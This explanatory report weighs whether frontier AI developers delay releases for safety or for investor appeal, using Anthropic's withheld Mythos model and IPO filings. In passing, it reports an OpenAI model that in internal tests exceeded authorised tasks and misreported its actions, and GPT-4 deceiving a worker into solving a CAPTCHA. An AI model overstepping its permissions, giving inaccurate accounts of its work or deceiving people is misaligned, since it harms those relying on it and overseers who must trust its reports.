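# Do AI developers delay releases for safety or to keep investors interested?

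## How AI models are released, delayed or withheld

In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it wanted defenders to have the model first. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. This sale and a private sale to other firms together raised more than $107 billion, a record, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

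Critics argue that a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is powerful, and investors want a stake in powerful models. Defenders answer that the dangers are real, and that keeping a finished product off the market is an expensive way to advertise it. The dispute goes back to 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse.

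This report is about frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer makes a safety-justified delay when it postpones, restricts or cancels a release and publicly gives safety as the reason. The definition relies only on the stated reason because people disagree about the real one.

### What it means to release a model

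An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. When training ends, only the developer has them. Releasing the model means giving outsiders some way to use it, which doesn't require sharing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The more open the release, the better outsiders can study the model and the less control the developer has over its use. Five forms of release matter for the dispute about delays.

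| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who can check claims about it | Whether it earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone, including by modifying the model | Not directly, if the download is free |
| Paid access | Anyone who signs up | Anyone can test its answers; outsiders cannot examine the weights | Yes, through subscriptions and fees |
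| Staged release | The public gets smaller or limited versions first | Outsiders can test the versions already out | Depends on the terms for each version |
| Restricted access | Organisations that the developer selects | Those organisations and invited testers | It can, sometimes at a high price |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The developer and anyone it invites | No sales, though the model can do valuable work |

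When a developer releases a model with open weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1, anyone can download and run it. Users can also remove its safeguards, for instance by training it further on harmful examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer that wrongly judges a model harmless cannot withdraw it. Leaks can also make weights public before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

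Paid access keeps the weights on the developer's computers or those of a cloud company. People use the model through an app such as ChatGPT, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). The developer can log requests, limit them and cut off a user. Outsiders can still learn a fair amount about the model by querying it; Solaiman notes that researchers worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models this way. Selling access to the Claude models is Anthropic's main source of income, so each month that it withholds a finished model probably costs it sales.

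OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing four sizes of the model from smallest to largest over nine months in 2019 while it and outside partners studied possible harms. A drawback of staged release is that the developer's warning concerns the largest version, which most outsiders cannot yet test.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations at first, then added about 150 more in June 2026, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) records that researchers outside the programme had no access to Mythos and could use only public models. They therefore could not rerun Anthropic's tests. Restricted access can also be temporary.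 Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone, but kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected users.

A company may use a model internally without releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it performs real tasks and produces value. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards than customers would get. Anthropic's employees were using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, argues that developers may have strong strategic and economic reasons to keep their best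 future systems internal permanently. A model that speeds up a company's own research could be worth more to the company if it isn't also sold to rivals.

Outsiders learn only what a company chooses to disclose about a model it withholds. A developer can keep a fully trained model unreleased and never mention that it exists, so withholding a model and announcing that it has been withheld are separate decisions.

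### How a developer decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for each stage of a model's development: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The evidence for moving a model to the next stage comes largely from tests. Staff measure how well it performs potentially dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. Red teams act as attackers and try to get round its safeguards. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much the model helps people with a difficult task. Anthropic ran one for Mythos Preview with biology PhD graduates, and also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations.

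Test results are not always conclusive. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of its objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely on trends and its staff's impressions. It conceded that its verdicts "increasingly rely on subjective judgments".

A developer's safety framework is a document that sets out how the company will identify and respond to severe risks, including what it will do after a test result. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the company commits to applying certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the levels are High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during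 development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

A developer can still release a model with a high risk rating if it meets certain conditions. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the first of its models to reach that level, and launched it with stronger safeguards. Developers can also withhold a model when their safety frameworks don't require it. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release and stated in the model's system card that its policy had not required this.

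These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the companies can change them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions, five of them that year. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework too, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Revision is reasonable when the technology moves this fast, but it makes "our framework requires it" a weaker statement than "the law requires it". However, OpenAI (2026) now publishes a document that matches its practices to California and EU rules.

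A system card is the report that a developer issues with a model, typically covering how the company trained and tested the model, what the tests found and what the limitations are. The company that sells the model writes the card, which is usually the fullest public evidence about a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their frameworks, and little outside assessment of any kind. When a model is on general sale, outsiders can at least compare the card with the product. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting it on general sale, so most readers had only the card.

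### Ordinary reasons for delay

Many delays can be explained by something other than danger. The most common reason is presumably that the model is unfinished and still makes too many mistakes or fails at the tasks customers want done.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has delayed a model for safety or because it is unfinished. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model went beyond the tasks people had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. A safety researcher would call this misalignment, but a business that planned to give the model access to its code or accounts would also be right to call the model defective.

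A developer may also delay a model because of the cost of running it for customers. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and a larger model generally needs more of both. A model may work well but cost more per answer than customers will pay, or the developer may lack the chips to serve millions of people while also training the next model. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outsiders rarely see enough to judge whether cost delayed a particular model. Mint, an Indian newspaper, pointed out that Glasswing participants would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. That price could mean that Mythos is expensive to run, but it could equally mean that Anthropic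 is charging rich customers more for a scarce product.

Governments can also interrupt a release. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, but disputed the grounds for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government cited national security, which is a kind of safety reason, but an interruption of this sort is poor evidence about what a developer wants because the government made the judgment.

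Rivals also affect the timing of releases. A company may hurry a launch to get ahead of a competitor, or wait so that a competitor's launch does not overshadow its own. It may also withhold technical details to prevent copying; Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property, along with misuse, among the reasons for withholding parts of a system. Competition can also loosen a safety rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework left open the option of releasing a model it rated a critical risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one.

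Several of these reasons can apply at once, including safety. A decision has a mixed motive when safety and commercial gain are both real reasons for it. For example, a company that is short of chips and worried about hackers has two reasons to keep a launch small, and it may mention only one.

### The financial terms

A private company raises money in funding rounds by selling new shares to a limited group of investors. Its valuation is the price those investors put on the whole company. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation in its latest round, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That figure is "pre-money", which means it excludes the cash the round would bring in.

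Annualised revenue is a company's sales over a short recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. If it based the April figure on a single month, its sales that month were about $2.5 billion. When a company is growing this quickly, its annualised revenue is much higher than its sales over the past year, and using it as a forecast means assuming that sales will not fall.

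An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Afterwards the shares trade on an exchange, and the company's valuation moves with their price. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion based on the shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees. Before an IPO in the United States, a company must file a prospectus on Form S-1 that describes its business and its risks. Warnings in the prospectus about what could harm the company or its shareholders are called risk factors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it.

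### Three separate questions

Arguments about safety-justified delays often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether the danger was real depends on what the model can do, how easily somebody could misuse it, and whether similar tools were already available. It does not depend on the developer's motives, because a company can profit from a true warning and sincere people can be wrong about their own model.

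The evidence for why a developer delayed a release includes what the tests showed, what the framework required, whether the company had the chips to serve the model, and what it gave up by waiting. Proof that the model is dangerous does not establish the reason, because a company could hold back a dangerous model mainly for lack of computing power. Mint took Google's participation in Glasswing as a sign that the threat was credible, since Google competes with Anthropic. That is reasonable evidence of danger, but it does not show whether Anthropic could have served the model to everyone.

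Anthropic said it publicised the delay of Mythos Preview because models with similar abilities would soon spread and defenders everywhere needed to prepare. It could instead have kept the model for its own staff and said nothing, or tried to warn the makers of vulnerable software privately. Investors could also read the announcement. Judging how much investors influenced the announcement requires examining what the company disclosed, when it did so, and whether defenders needed all of it.

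## The argument that safety warnings help to raise money

Critics usually make this argument in a sentence or two, so it helps to write out the steps:

1. Frontier developers need investors to expect AI that is far more capable than today's.
2. A developer strengthens that expectation when it announces that it is withholding a dangerous model.
3. Developers know this, and the knowledge affects what they say or do.
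4. Therefore the safety reason that a developer gives for a delay is false, exaggerated or incomplete.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers need high expectations | Investors pay prices that today's sales cannot justify | Investors would pay as much if models stopped improving |
| 2. Warnings raise expectations | Investors pay more after a warning than after an ordinary announcement of an equally good model | Investors ignore the warning, or pay less because they fear lost sales, lawsuits or regulation |
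| 3. Developers act on this | Internal messages show staff planning a warning around a funding round | Staff give the same warnings in private, or when the company is not raising money |
| 4. The stated reason is false, exaggerated or incomplete | Test results are weaker than the announcement, or records show another reason for the delay | Outside testers confirm the danger, and records show that it decided the matter |

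Nobody can directly observe the comparison that step 2 requires. Investors valued Anthropic more highly after it announced Mythos, but they might have paid just as much after a cheerful announcement of the same model. People in the industry also disagree about whether alarming statements are good marketing. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea that such warnings were the main reason the public dislikes AI, and mentioned that some people had urged Anthropic to run an upbeat campaign instead (quoted in Willison, 2026).

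The best evidence for step 3 would be private, so critics mostly rely on timing. Goldman (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it confidentially filed for an IPO. But Daily Sabah reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks while trying to raise capital. At that pace, almost any warning or launch will fall close to some financial event, so timing alone is weak evidence.

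Even if steps 1 to 3 are true, they show only that the developer had a motive. A surgeon who is paid per operation has a motive to recommend surgery, which may be a reason to get a second opinion, but it does not show that the patient is healthy. To show that a safety reason is false or exaggerated, critics need evidence about the model or about how the developer made its decision. They can much more easily show that the reason is incomplete, because investors need only have been one consideration among several. But people can easily go from this weaker claim to suggesting that the company lied.

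### Four versions of the accusation

In the harshest version of the argument, the developer invents the danger. It knows the model is fairly harmless, or is holding it back for another reason, such as a shortage of chips, and tells the public a frightening story. Gary Marcus comes close to saying this in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that the same people have followed for seven years. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped to write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019 and later helped to found Anthropic. Marcus sees the same sequence in Anthropic's warning about Mythos, the jump in the company's valuation and the release of Fable 5.

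There is an overlap in people, but a company that released its models in stages for safety reasons would also warn people, attract press coverage, and release the model once it had safeguards. An invented danger would also have been hard to keep up, since the organisations with access to Mythos could have contradicted Anthropic, although their free credits may have made them less willing to do so. Marcus is an academic and isn't selling a rival model, but he is one of the best-known critics of AI hype, so he has a reputation to defend here.

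A developer can also exaggerate a danger that is partly real. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that the card left out how the people running the test had prompted the model and intervened. It suggests that companies may volunteer such stories because the stories are excellent advertising. The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, but it doesn't show why OpenAI left those details out.

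In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, makes a more technical complaint about Mythos. She notes that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing automated security tools or give a false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports a flaw that isn't there. Without those figures it is hard to tell how much of the danger was new, and most outside experts could not find out because Anthropic withheld the model. Henry Ajder, another specialist quoted in the article, thought the claims looked substantial. Khlaaf has relevant expertise, having worked on safety at OpenAI until 2021, but she also has a side in the argument because her institute campaigns for tighter control of the industry.

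In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport goes further and recommends discounting AI companies' own claims almost entirely. This seems too strong, because a reader who followed the advice would dismiss true warnings along with inflated ones, and would also have to ignore a company's reassurances.

In a milder version of the argument, the danger is real and the delay is justified, but the developer publicises them because publicity helps to bring in money. Khlaaf told The Guardian that Mythos was "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", according to a list of press statements kept by the AI Now Institute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Altman is far from neutral, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, both companies filed preliminary IPO papers at about the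 same time, and OpenAI has itself delayed models on safety grounds. Marketing can also be accurate, so neither remark implies that Mythos was harmless.

In the mildest version of the argument, the developer believes its warnings, but commercial incentives have shaped that belief. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues something like this in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 Stratechery essay. He sympathises with people who call Anthropic's announcements scaremongering for marketing. He also found Fable extremely impressive, and can believe that Anthropic had good reason to introduce it cautiously.

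Thompson's main observation is that Anthropic's safety reasoning keeps leading to policies that suit its business. When it launched Fable 5, the company began to keep data from all users for 30 days, including business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to stop people from bypassing the model's safeguards. The data is also very valuable for training, and Thompson suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on it, although the company said it would not. Anthropic also made Fable give worse help to people building their own frontier models, without telling them. It said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, and estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon backed down, and Fable now openly passes such requests to an older model.

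Thompson thinks these explanations work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications", though a cynic would call them excuses. The company attracts researchers who want to build immensely powerful AI and believe they will be more careful with it than anyone else, so the staff's beliefs rarely conflict with the needs of the business. Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right.

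None of these examples shows Anthropic warning about a model to raise money, but the same process could plausibly work there. A company full of people who expect very powerful AI will naturally describe a new model in alarming terms, and will hear few objections from investors who expect the same thing. This version of the argument is very hard to test, because outsiders can't easily tell whether profit influenced a belief that is both sincere and profitable. Cases in which safety and revenue conflict are more informative.

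Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has suggested both dishonesty and sincere error as explanations for such warnings. In a post quoted by The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun said that Amodei, who warns about AGI while building it, is either dishonest or corrupt, or has a "huge superiority complex". On Mythos, LeCun settled on sincere error, calling the drama "BS from self-delusion", as TelecomLive reported. This conflicts with Marcus's account, in which the company is knowingly running a routine. LeCun was replying to Aisle, a security company that said smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same work. Both have a commercial interest, since Aisle sells AI security products and LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is betting against large language models. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun told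 the audience at a technology fair that these models offer no path to human-level intelligence.

### Criti-hype and deep hype

The idea that alarm can help to sell a technology is older than Mythos. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. LeCun (2023), who praised the essay, summarised criti-hype as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a technology and so mirrors the hype of its advocates. Such critics accept the advocates' claims about what the technology can do but conclude that its effects will be terrible.

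Doug Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. Doctorow is referring to the overblown claim that Meta is uniquely good at making people buy things. Critics who warn that Meta can control minds are repeating the claim Zuckerberg makes to investors.

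Vinsel was writing about outside critics, who usually have no shares to sell. A developer that warns about its own model is both critic and seller, which makes the idea more relevant to step 2. An investor who accepts the warning also accepts a claim about what the model can do. However, "criti-hype" applies only if the danger is imagined. If Mythos really could break into well-defended software, someone who repeated Anthropic's warning was passing on useful information, regardless of its effect on the share price.

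*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies a related idea to the whole pursuit of AGI. Deep hype is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Present events can't easily disprove such a promise, so it can attract investment for much longer than ordinary hype about a particular product or breakthrough, which usually fades within a few years. The paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise. Four concern what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it would be worth. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

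In most accounts, people who hype a technology exaggerate its benefits and play down its limits. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI's promoters also gain by exaggerating its harms. Talk of extinction makes AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, and lets its developers present themselves as its responsible guardians. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such fears "wishful worries", a borrowed term for imagined threats that draw attention away from current problems. Venture capitalists benefit too, since their business depends on large bets on technologies that don't exist yet.

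The paper is theoretical. It interprets public statements and does not measure whether frightening ones raise more money than hopeful ones. Its argument also applies better to general warnings about AGI than to a withheld model. Nobody can yet check whether AGI will end civilisation, but Anthropic's claims were about a finished model, and the organisations with access could start checking them at once.

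### Did the warnings cause the investment?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the hype claim into a formal argument and then tested it. Their first premise is that public discussion of existential risk, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
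- It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI is causing today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment grew while people were discussing whether AI could cause human extinction, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the discussion caused the growth. A simpler explanation, they argue, is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about it. They add that even if fear did bring in investment, some of the money could go towards dealing with current harms.

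The objection about causation also applies to withheld models. Training a much more capable model gives a developer more to warn about and makes the company more valuable to investors, so warnings and valuations would rise together even if no investor read the warnings. The jump in Anthropic's valuation, which Marcus treats as significant, would therefore be expected whether or not the warning had any effect.

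Still, Swoboda and colleagues show only that the causal claim lacked evidence in early 2025, not that it is false. They were also writing about a broad public debate, and a single announcement by a company about to sell shares might work differently. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper's defence of such warnings isn't disinterested either.

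They also point out that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products, which makes it seem odd that AI companies would advertise theirs. But smokers don't want the chemicals that cause cancer, whereas AI companies' customers and investors want much of the ability that makes a model dangerous. For example, a model that is good at breaking into software is probably also good at writing it. This overlap is the best reason to take step 2 seriously.

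### Other complaints about safety warnings

Critics also accuse developers of several other motives that are easy to confuse with raising money. David Sacks, an entrepreneur who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Daily Sabah notes that LeCun has argued much the same. Sacks generally wants lighter regulation, and he served an administration that has repeatedly clashed with Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* observes that many of the industry's critics agree with Sacks that the warnings are self-serving, but because they think the warnings make the companies seem more valuable and powerful.

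One way to test Sacks's charge is to look at what a company lobbies for. In July 2026 Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter in support of open models, which Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and repeated that it wanted tighter controls on things like the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's, that frightening talk from executives helps to keep regulators away. Either accusation could be true of a company even if it raised no money from investors as a result.

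Others complain that warnings about the future distract from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, points to job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says that Anthropic's safety policy has from the start focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the everyday errors of chatbots. This complaint is about whether warnings distract the public and politicians, not whether they attract investors, and a warning could do either without the other.

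In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as progress on safety. They compared dozens of models and found that many supposed safety tests largely measure ability. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to judge how well a model follows people's preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as an improvement in safety. The fundraising argument instead accuses companies of using talk about safety to convince investors that their models are capable.

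### A silent delay and a loud one

Suppose two developers, Quiet and Loud, have trained identical models, and tests show that the models can break into widely used software. Each company delays release for four months while it builds safeguards and the software's makers repair the flaws. Quiet tells only those makers what it found. Loud also publishes a long report, briefs journalists and gives interviews about how worried it is, and during those months it raises money at a much higher valuation.

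Quiet and Loud had the same good reason to wait. That reason doesn't explain Loud's interviews, since Quiet waited just as long without giving any, so Loud must have had some further purpose. This may have been a respectable one, such as reaching the makers of obscure software whom nobody had thought to call, or alerting governments before a less careful company built something similar, but Loud may also have wanted to attract investors.

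Suppose a leaked email shows that Loud's executives planned the whole campaign to raise the company's valuation. People would be right to read Loud's next announcement more sceptically. But Loud's model could still break into the same software, as Quiet's tests confirm, and releasing it early would still have been reckless.

The four versions of the accusation predict different behaviour. If both models were harmless, Quiet would release its own, because a company gains no publicity from a delay that it keeps secret. So if outsiders later discover that a developer withheld a model for safety and told nobody, they have good evidence that it did not invent the danger. To detect exaggeration, they could compare Loud's public report with what Quiet privately told the software makers. If Loud was publicising a real danger for money, its report might describe many impressive feats but give few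 details that defenders could use. Sincere bias is the hardest to detect, because Loud's staff would honestly say that the public needed to know. Outsiders would have to ask whether the staff would have felt this so strongly if the publicity had threatened their funding round.

Outsiders rarely hear about companies like Quiet. Almost every delay they know about was announced, so the heavy publicity around those delays isn't enough to show that developers delay models for publicity.

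The thought experiment also assumes that the two delays are equal, but in practice publicity might help to pay for a delay. If Loud expects its campaign to attract enough investment to cover four months of lost sales, it can afford to hold back a borderline model that Quiet would feel obliged to release. Money would then have influenced the delay as well as the announcement, and the public might be safer as a result.

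## Why developers need investors to expect far more capable AI

The critics first claim that developers need investors to expect AI far more capable than today's. This was easy to believe when the companies had little to sell. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was taking in more than $5 billion a month, so the claim now depends on what the companies earn, what they have promised to spend and what their investors have paid for.

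### Sales, losses and cash

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion on its operations but reported a net loss of $104 billion. About $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar financing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $10 billion and can swap the loan for 1% of a company worth $1 trillion. If the company's value doubles, the investor's claim is worth $20 billion, and accounting rules require the company to record the extra $10 billion as a loss, although it has paid no cash. This loss grows when investors become more optimistic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) shows that Anthropic's loss of this kind rose from $1 billion in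 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025 as its valuation increased.

Anthropic's operating profit or loss is a better guide to whether it needs outside money. The 2025 figures below come from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and the quarterly ones from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
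|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion | About $42 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million | $66.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | $23.3 billion |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on two expenses. It spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

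Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, having raised $141.1 billion in total. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company is already profitable for most purposes.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from a loss of $10.1 billion in the second, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. But this accounting difference can't explain the difference in losses.

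OpenAI has covered its losses by raising money. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). In November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). Investors who pay that much for a company with these losses must expect it to become a very different business.

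### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Press reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion and at more than $800 billion. The lower figure comes from a confidential version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) lists the commitments that make up the $518 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reaches the higher figure by adding up the deals in the public prospectus of 26 October. Comparing the two lists explains the whole difference.

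| Supplier | In the $518 billion figure ($bn) | In the $807 billion figure ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| SpaceXAI (maximum) | 84.5 | 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| AMD (approximate) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Nscale and Lambda | not included | 85.9 |
| Further Google-designed chips (highest estimate) | not included | 150.0 |
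| Total | 518.2 | 807.0 |

About half of the $289 billion gap is therefore an estimate of what Anthropic may pay for chips that suppliers will deliver from 2028 to 2031. Most of the rest comes from two suppliers missing from the lower figure and a larger deal with SpaceXAI.

Anthropic's own total, given in an amended filing on 2 November, was $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases. The company raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

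Anthropic doesn't owe all this money at once. Reuters reported that the $518 billion is spread over a decade, so the Korea Times was wrong to report earlier that the company planned to spend it "in coming year". According to the November filing, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045. Anthropic can also leave the SpaceXAI deals on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. But about 80% of the $518 billion was either impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

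Anthropic's commitments are largely a bet that better models will bring in much more money. It would not need all this capacity to serve its current customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving them took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, while at least two-thirds went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

Investors have lent against that bet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt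 but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. This counts somewhat against the critics, because a lender earns a fixed return and mostly needs Anthropic to keep paying its bills, whether or not AGI arrives. Shareholders, however, gain whenever expectations for the company rise.

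### How expected AGI enters a valuation

PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Its annualised revenue at the time was about $47 billion, so investors were paying for a business seven to ten times as large.

Some of that growth could come from wider use of existing models. Anthropic's business customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as the same customers had a year earlier. But the models also improved a great deal during that year, and if they stopped improving, rivals would presumably catch up and force prices down. So the valuation probably requires better models, though not necessarily AGI.

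A simple formula shows how AGI could matter anyway:

**value of the company = current business + (probability of very capable AI × what it would be worth to the company)**

Suppose a developer's current business, including its ordinary growth, is worth $500 billion. Suppose also that investors see a 5% chance that the developer will build AI able to do most intellectual work, and that this would be worth an extra $10 trillion to the company. They would value the company at $500 billion plus 5% of $10 trillion, or $1 trillion. These numbers are invented, but the total is close to Anthropic's valuation in May.

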